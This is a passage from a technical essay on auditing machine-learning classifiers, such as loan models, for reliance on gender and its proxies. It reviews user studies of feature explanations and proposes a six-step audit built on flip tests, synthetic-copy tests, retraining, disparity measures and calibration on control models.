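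Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 percent of recommendations, compared with 31 percent for those who gave the highest. The ratio of correct to incorrect overrides did not depend on the rating. Seeing that a model uses gender may be a reason to distrust it, but does not help people tell which of its predictions are wrong.

The highlights changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3 percent of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 percent of men professors. Gendered highlights reduced this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made fewer such errors about women and more about men. Task-related highlights, which included no gendered words, widened the gap while making participants more confident that the model was fair.

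### When the list contains a proxy

Participants in that experiment could easily recognise "she" or "husband" as a sign of gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared gender itself with a less obvious proxy. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added a gender and a university to each, and made women less likely to have repaid in the data. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the university, which for some women was a women's college.

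In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women. Participants in the explanation groups also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. After the first round, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at too low a rate compared with men. Some participants in the university groups also learned which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

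The table shows the statistically significant effects. Parity is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men in the participants' own decisions.

| Information added | Gender shown: noticing unfairness | Gender shown: parity | University shown: noticing unfairness | University shown: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | More | Lower | No change | Lower |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | No change | No change | No change | No change |
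| Bias and link to gender disclosed, no explanation | – | – | More | No change |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | No change | No change | More | Higher |
| Bias and link to gender disclosed, with explanation | – | – | More | Higher |

The explanation exposed the model's use of gender but not its use of the proxy. The negative bar for a women's college was an accurate attribution, but some participants wrongly took it as a fact about the college. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

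In both cases, the explanation also led participants to approve fewer women. Measured accuracy rose, partly because the researchers had made gender predictive of repayment, so a participant who adopted the model's bias would tend to be right more often. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's in every condition.

Disclosure improved parity only for participants who saw both the university and an explanation. The survey after the first round, which asked whether the model was fair across genders, could account for part of that improvement, although parity did not change significantly among participants who answered the same question without seeing explanations. The improvement only made up for the earlier harm. Participants who had both an explanation and the disclosures noticed more unfairness than those who had neither, but their decisions were no more equal.

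### Analysts and official overseers

Most of these participants were lay people or had a general background in machine learning. No published study appears to have given professional bias auditors classifiers whose reliance on a sensitive attribute was known to the researchers, and counted how many the auditors judged correctly. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* covers 3,735 cases in which analysts worked with a model and Shapley explanations in a high-stakes setting. The explanations did not improve the analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence. If bias auditors respond the same way, a list of features will make their reports sound more certain without making them more accurate.

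An overseer has to interpret the evidence even when it is a number. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, discusses an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent. This signals unfairness by the provider's standard, but the overseer or a supervisor will often have discretion over whether to judge the result unfair.

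Selection rates in small groups call for caution because they can differ widely by chance. If every candidate had the same 35 percent chance of selection, one sex's rate would still fall below 80 percent of the other's in about 72 percent of groups of twenty. A feature list is harder to judge than the ratio of selection rates because it has no agreed threshold.

### Why the results differ

Prior knowledge explains part of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable results. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators about racial bias, so the annotators knew what to look for, while half of the groups in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not. Goyal and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed only what participants knew and kept the task and display the same. Participants who saw a university and an explanation recognised the unfairness only after learning about it.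 But knowledge is not always enough, since Adebayo and colleagues' participants failed to reject faulty models even when they had both a warning and a heatmap.

Gendered highlights led to more overrides in one experiment, while a bar for gender led participants to approve fewer women in another. Participants noticed the use of gender in both, and prior knowledge does not explain the difference. The tasks may explain it. Readers can form their own view of a person's occupation from a biography, but few people can tell from a short profile whether a stranger will repay a loan, so they may rely more on the model.

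The displays also differed. Schoeffer and colleagues' display for the gendered model showed only gendered words as reasons for its recommendations, so a participant who dismissed those words had no other reason from the model to agree. Goyal and colleagues' chart showed gender beside five ordinary features, so a participant could disapprove of the gender bar and still find grounds for refusal in the others, or just count the bars. Even after learning of the bias, one participant predicted late repayment for a woman because she seemed "to have more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the gender bar. Real top-k lists usually look more like this chart, so the increase in overrides may not carry over to them. Neither experiment varied the task and the display separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

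Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the way an explanation is displayed affects how well people judge unfairness. The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether they show the direction of each word's effect, and annotators' ratings tracked unfairness somewhat better without it. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without a direction helped them more. Readers don't need the direction to detect reliance on a sensitive feature, and they may see it as a reason to accept the prediction.

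Other displays present the bias directly or let people see it in the outputs. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with visual explanations designed to highlight racial bias in the AI's recommendations. Their decisions became fairer, but the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. According to the paper, the choice of fairness criterion is also likely to influence what people do.

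When users of *WeAudit* (2025), a tool for auditing image generators, compared the outputs of different prompts, they often discovered harms they had previously missed. About 74 percent of their 164 audit reports involved such comparisons. The equivalent for a loan model would be showing the result of a flip test beside the applicant's score. Readers would then not have to infer from a feature ranking whether the model relies on the sensitive attribute, but nobody seems to have compared the two displays in an experiment with auditors.

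## A measurement design that separates reliance from correlation

A flip test can show that a model responds to the gender entry, but not whether gender adds information that the other entries lack, whether proxies would have the same effect if gender were removed, or whether women get fewer loans. The six steps below use a separate test for each of these questions.

### 1. State the claim

The auditor should start by writing down a claim that a test could contradict. "The model discriminates by gender" is too vague, but any of these would do:

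- Direct reliance: changing only the gender entry reverses the decision for at least 1 percent of applicants.
- Proxy reliance: the model uses entries that carry information about gender, and this lowers women's scores.
- Outcome disparity: women's approval rate is at least 5 percentage points below men's.

Even specialists sometimes skip this step. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria "had no effect" on a drug's measured benefit. They could have tested that claim directly by dropping one criterion and recalculating the benefit.

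Proxy reliance is the hardest of the three to establish. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model may ignore a potential proxy because the proxy does not predict the outcome or because other features predict the outcome better. Even if the model uses the proxy, the protected group may not be worse off. An auditor therefore has to show that the feature carries information about the attribute, that the output depends on the feature, and that this dependence disadvantages the group.

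The definition also has to avoid flagging every model, because with enough inputs, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from all of them together. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore requires a proxy and the protected attribute to predict each other. A whole application form may predict gender, but gender does not predict the whole form, so the form is not a proxy. The entry "husband" comes much closer to meeting the requirement.

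### 2. Change the entry and rerun the model

The auditor runs the flip test on real applicants, with the model exactly as the lender uses it. The report should give the size and direction of the score changes and the share of decisions reversed in each direction, because an average alone can mislead. In the earlier bank model with two features, recording a person as a man instead of a woman lowers the score by 0.2 for home owners and raises it by 0.6 for everyone else. The average change of +0.2 doesn't show that the score falls for home owners or that the flip reverses every decision.

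If the auditor can test only a sample, finding no reversals puts an upper limit on the true share of applicants with reversals, and a larger sample lowers that limit. For 300 randomly chosen applicants, the limit is about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Some models give partly random outputs. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes two ways to define influence for them. One holds the random element fixed while changing the entry, and the other compares the probabilities of each output. These can give different results. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each applicant and approves men on heads and women on tails. Changing an applicant's gender always reverses the decision if the toss is held fixed, but it leaves the probability of approval at one half.

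#### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, gave an early formal version of this test. They choose a quantity of interest Q, such as women's approval rate, and define the influence of entry i as

influence of i = Q(real data) − Q(data with entry i replaced by random draws).

The method replaces one input with random draws from that input's overall distribution and keeps the real values of the others. In the paper's example, a moving company's model takes gender and weight-lifting ability as inputs and approves 20 percent of women. Replacing gender at random doesn't change the approval rate for women, while replacing weight-lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 percent. The model therefore uses lifting ability rather than gender, even though gender is correlated with its decisions.

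Datta and colleagues trained four types of classifier on census incomes and on a survey of young people's arrests, with and without gender as an input. They measured gender's average influence, which is the share of classifications that change when gender is replaced at random. This was between 0.012 and 0.149 with gender as an input and exactly zero without it. The correlation between gender and the classifier's output hardly differed, ranging from 0.213 to 0.265 with gender and from 0.215 to 0.260 without it. An auditor who looked only at the correlation could not have told which models used gender.

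These figures are smaller than flip-test results because a random draw often returns the original value. About a third of the people in the income data are women, so a random draw changes a person's gender about 44 percent of the time (2 × 0.33 × 0.67). If a flip would reverse the same share of men's and women's classifications, random replacement reverses about 0.44 times that share. Gender had an influence of 0.044 in one of the income classifiers, so under that assumption a flip would reverse about 10 percent of its classifications.

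Changing one entry at a time can miss joint effects. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues examined in the income data, replacing any single entry had no effect on the classification. They illustrate this with a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. Someone young and poor is still rejected if either entry changes alone, but is approved if both change. The auditor should therefore record scores as well as decisions, and change related entries, such as gender and title, together.

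#### Combinations that do not exist

Changing only the gender of a man recorded as "husband" produces a woman recorded as "husband", an unrealistic input like the pregnant men mentioned earlier. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling can also create unrealistic inputs, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

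It helps to report results separately for all records, for records whose changed version resembles real people (unmarried applicants, for example), and for a test that changes "husband" to "wife" along with gender. If the score responds to gender only in impossible records, such as a female "husband", the program uses the gender entry, but a rule without gender could give every real applicant the same score as the program does.

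Dropping all the implausible records would be a mistake. When a model splits its weight between gender and title, changing only one entry almost always produces an implausible record, such as a man with the title "Ms", so few records would be left to test.

### 3. Compare the attribute with synthetic copies

A flip test does not show why the model came to use gender. The column may contain information about repayment that no other column has, or the training method may have given it weight merely because it resembles a useful column. Synthetic copies can separate these explanations:

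1. Fit a model that predicts gender from the other features.
2. Draw a new gender for each applicant with the predicted probabilities, ignoring whether the applicant repaid.
3. Retrain the classifier with the new column in place of the real one, and compute the new column's attribution.
4. Repeat this K times and compare the results with the attribution of the real column.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call this the conditional randomization test. Its p-value is

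p = (1 + number of copies whose attribution is at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1).

With 99 copies, two of which match or exceed the real column, p is 0.03. If gender adds no information about repayment once the other features are known, the real column and the copies have the same statistical relation to everything else in the table, including repayment. The real column's attribution is then no more likely to be the largest than any copy's. This holds for any classifier and any attribution method, although a poor method will often miss information that gender does add. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) compares methods for finding relevant features and reports that SHAP was among the poor performers.

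#### Why shuffling is not enough

Shuffling breaks the column's link with repayment, but also its links with the other features. This makes the shuffled column an unfair comparison for a real column that is correlated with those features.

Suppose age and credit history, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8, and repayment depends only on credit history. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives credit history a weight of 0.81 and age a weight of 0.14, because the penalty spreads weight across correlated features. The next table compares this result with the weights of the two kinds of substitute column. In its second row, repayment also depends on age itself, with a coefficient of 0.3.

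| What repayment depends on | Weight of real age | Weight of shuffled age | Weight of synthetic copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history only | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Credit history and age | 0.38 | 0 | 0.17 |

An auditor who compared real age with shuffled age would conclude that age carries information of its own in both cases, but the synthetic copies show that it does so only in the second.

In the first row, age adds no information, but raising the age entry by one standard deviation still changes the model's score by 0.14. A result no higher than the copies' therefore does not rule out direct reliance. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, for continuous features, a feature adds no information exactly when it has no effect on the output, provided that the outcome is an exact, sufficiently regular function of the features and the other features do not fully determine the one in question.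 Real loan data rarely meet these conditions.

A positive result does not justify using the attribute either. If past managers gave women unfairly low ratings, gender adds information about ratings.

#### Making good copies

The test depends on how well the model generates the copies. If the copies of age had a correlation of 0.6 with credit history instead of 0.8, they would get a weight of only 0.07 in the first row, and the real column's weight of 0.14 would wrongly suggest that age carries information.

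Candès and colleagues argue that analysts often know more about how features relate to one another than about how they determine the outcome, partly because analysts can study the relationships between features using records without outcomes. A lender has many such records, since it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. For continuous features such as age, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column to a normal distribution and predict the feature from the others. They then shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal after the conversion.

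Near-copies of the sensitive attribute weaken the test, however well the auditor generates the substitutes. When title matches gender for 99 percent of applicants, a synthetic gender column differs from the real one for only about 2 percent of them, while a shuffled column differs for half, so the test has little to detect. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) similarly finds that strong correlation limits a related importance measure.

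The p-value of gender's coefficient in an ordinary logistic regression can be badly wrong when there are many features, although it is much quicker to obtain. In simulations by Candès and colleagues with 500 records and 200 features, a feature with no effect had a p-value below 0.05 in 17 to 19 percent of cases instead of the expected 5 percent.

Using 99 copies takes 99 extra training runs. Candès and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for data with thousands of features, each of which needs its own test. This is less of a problem in a bias audit, which usually tests one or a few attributes. Their alternative, called knockoffs, needs less computation because it trains one model on all the features together with a synthetic partner for each. In an artificial dataset with 20 features, three of which predicted the outcome, *Beyond Importance Scores* (2021) found that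 those three were more important than their partners, while the other features were similar in importance to theirs.

Knockoffs can give considerably different results between runs, and they provide only a one-bit p-value for each feature. *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2020) proposes a faster form of the copy test that gives ordinary p-values and varies very little between runs.

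### 4. Retrain without the attribute and with other seeds

The auditor next deletes the gender column, retrains the model and compares its accuracy and predictions with the original's. If neither changes much, the remaining columns can replace gender, though the original model may still have used it, as with gender and title.

A loss of accuracy is also ambiguous. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome is the square of one feature, and the table includes that square as a second column. Removing the second column makes a linear model less accurate, even though the first column contains the same information. The synthetic-copy test has a related weakness because its attributions also depend on the type of model, but it compares the real column with copies subject to the same restriction.

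Deleting the gender column has no predictable effect on outcomes. Datta and colleagues trained eight pairs of classifiers, with and without gender. Removing gender widened the gap between men's and women's rates of positive classification in four pairs and narrowed it in the other four. The gap rose from 0.302 to 0.377 for a decision tree on the income data and fell from 0.223 to 0.129 for a random forest on the arrest data.

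#### Variation between training runs

Retraining the original version with different random seeds shows whether the deployed model is typical. For each run, the auditor should record gender's rank and the flip-test result.

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for whether two features keep the same order across runs. It divides the average difference between their attributions by its standard error, and treats the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. This threshold is too lenient. Suppose gender's attribution exceeds savings' by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. With 25 runs, the statistic is 0.02 / (0.05/5) = 2, so the pair passes, but by their own formula the order still reverses in about 34 percent of runs. Passing the test means the average difference is probably real, but someone auditing a single model needs to know how often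 the order reverses. For it to reverse in at most 2.5 percent of runs, the average difference has to be about twice the standard deviation.

#### Tests for proxies

A model without a gender column always passes a flip test on gender, so the auditor has to change the suspected proxies instead. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) describes an earlier definition that also covers proxies formed by intermediate calculations, such as a sum of several inputs. The auditor replaces the calculation's result with its value for a randomly chosen person, keeps everything else fixed and counts how often the decision changes. The calculation counts as a proxy only if it is also associated with the protected attribute.

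If the auditor doesn't suspect a particular proxy, they can remove information about gender from all the features at once. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) does this by changing the data just enough that the other features no longer predict the attribute. It then runs the model on the altered data and attributes any loss of accuracy to the removed information. Suppose a lender's score depends only on credit history, which is longer on average for men but has the same spread for both groups. Shifting both groups to the same average removes the information about gender.

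The scores will change, which shows that they depend on information credit history shares with gender. They would change the same way whether the lender chose credit history because it predicts repayment or because it tracks gender.

Reliance is harder to test with images. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that testing pixels as a proxy for skin colour would require pictures of people who differ in skin colour but are otherwise identical.

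### 5. Measure the gaps between groups

The auditor measures outcome disparity by comparing approval rates between groups of real applicants and, where the true outcomes are known, error rates.

Datta and colleagues also measured each entry's influence on the gap between men and women. In a decision forest trained on the income data, sex ranked ninth of 13 entries for its influence on individual classifications, so a top-5 list would have left it out. But it ranked second for its influence on the gap. Replacing sex at random narrowed the gap by 7 percentage points, and replacing marital status narrowed it by 9.

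A feature correlated with a protected attribute can also reduce a disparity. In the arrest data, drug history is correlated with race, but replacing its values at random widened the gap between racial groups by 8 points. Deleting drug history because of that correlation might have made the outcomes less equal. The fairness scores in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* are positive for features of this kind.

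Lenders often do not record race. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes combining the lender's records with an outside source, such as a census, to generate an artificial dataset that includes both the model's inputs and the missing attribute. In its experiments, fairness measures from the artificial data were close to those from the real data. But the method has to fill in relationships that neither source contains. If the sources share only occupation, for example, they do not show how savings differ by race within an occupation.

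### 6. Calibrate the list on control models

An auditor who still wants to use a top-k list needs to measure its error rates on control models with the same kind of data, training method and explanation method as the audited model. Error rates for one explanation method may not apply to another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

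The auditor trains some models with planted reliance and some without, then changes the inputs to confirm the difference, as Adebayo and colleagues did with radiographs. For a loan model, the auditor could alter the repayment labels in one set of training data so that gender matters, while leaving gender correlated with the other features in both sets. The auditor should also vary the strength of the planted effect. Datta and colleagues did this by giving people random ZIP codes and having the classifier reject everyone in the protected group who lived in certain ones. Gender's influence rose almost in proportion to the share of ZIP codes affected.

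The auditor also has to decide how much reliance counts. If a model completely ignores gender, gender's exact interventional Shapley value is zero, so it would appear among the top features only if the list had room for features with zero attribution. But if "reliance" means, for instance, that flipping gender reverses at least 2 percent of decisions, false alarms are possible, because a model in which the flip reverses 0.5 percent could still have gender in its top five.

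Suppose the control models give the error rates below and 20 percent of the models in use rely on gender. All figures are invented for illustration.

| List | Reliant models flagged | Other models flagged | Predictive value | Share of unflagged models that are reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Top 5 | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Top 10 | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |

A short list is better for supporting an accusation, while a long one is better for ruling models out. The error rates are also uncertain. If the top-5 figures came from 50 control models of each kind, their 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 67 to 89 percent and 19 to 44 percent. Combining the ends of these intervals would give predictive values from 28 to 54 percent.

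#### Following the list with a flip test

In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 40 rely on gender. Gender appears in the top-5 list for 32 of those 40 and for 48 of the other 160, so the list's predictive value is 32/80, or 40 percent. The auditor then runs a flip test on the 80 flagged models. If the test detects 95 percent of reliant models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, on average 30.4 reliant models and 2.4 others remain, which raises the predictive value to 30.4/32.8, or about 93 percent.

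This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Among models without reliance, those wrongly listed must be no more likely than the rest to fail the flip test, and the same must hold for missed reliance. Impossible records can violate this assumption. Interventional Shapley values and careless flip tests both run the model on women recorded as "husband", so both may flag a model that responds to gender only in such records. The flip test's 5 percent false-alarm rate means eight false alarms among all 160 models without reliance. If all eight are among the 48 that the list flagged, the predictive value is only about 79 percent.

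A list of top features and a small flip test may both miss a model that uses gender for only a few applicants, so passing both is less reassuring than their separate detection rates suggest.

If flip tests are easy to run, the auditor has little reason to use the list as a filter. Testing all 200 models would find 38 of the 40 reliant ones instead of about 30. It would also produce eight false alarms, for a predictive value of 83 percent (38 of 46). The auditor could then examine the 46 flagged models more closely.

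Flip tests on a random sample of models can also provide the missing estimate of π, the share of models that rely on the attribute. With the same error rates, the expected share of positive results is 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π). If 23 percent of the sampled models test positive, π is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90, or 20 percent. A regulator with access to many lenders' models could make this estimate, but an auditor hired by one bank probably could not.

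### What access each test needs

A flip test needs neither the training data nor the true outcomes, while the tests that involve retraining need almost everything the developer has.

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Flip test | Permission to run the deployed model on altered records that include the attribute or suspected proxies |
| Removing the attribute's trace | The same, plus each person's value of the attribute and, to measure accuracy, the true outcomes |
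| Synthetic copies | Training data with outcomes and the attribute, the training code, and time for many training runs |
| Retraining | The same, but with fewer training runs |
| Group disparities | Decisions and group membership, plus true outcomes for error rates |
| Calibration | Comparable data and the same training and explanation methods, but not the deployed model |

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns, as do Sarpong and Commey, that a model's owner can make its explanations look innocuous. Auditors should therefore run the tests themselves wherever possible.

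### Reading the results together

The final table gives the most likely conclusion for each pattern of results. A model can fit more than one row, for example by using both gender and a proxy for it. If flipping gender doesn't change a model's output but real gender clearly beats its synthetic copies, the auditor should check whether the copies are poor or whether the retrained models differ from the deployed one. The equal treatment test of Mougan and colleagues can add evidence of a difference between groups, but it cannot distinguish between these rows.

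The "unused but correlated" and "redundant use" rows correspond to two of the four misleading small models described earlier. The employer who added points for women to offset career breaks belongs in the last row. In the remaining model, gender decided the outcome but had an attribution of zero. The flip test detects that effect wherever gender ranks in the list.

| Conclusion | Flip test on the attribute | Attribution compared with synthetic copies | Retraining or proxy test | Gap between groups |
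|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused but correlated | No change | No higher | Removing the attribute changes little | May or may not exist |
| Redundant use | Output changes | No higher | Removing the attribute changes little, because other features replace it | May or may not exist |
| Direct reliance with information of its own | Output changes | Higher | Removing the attribute usually lowers accuracy | Needs separate measurement |
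| Proxy reliance | No change, or not an input | Not informative about proxies | Changing a proxy or removing the attribute's trace changes the output | Often exists, but proxies can offset one another |
| Use that narrows a gap | Output changes in favour of the group that would otherwise do worse | Either result is possible | Removing the attribute widens the gap | Small or absent while the model uses the attribute |
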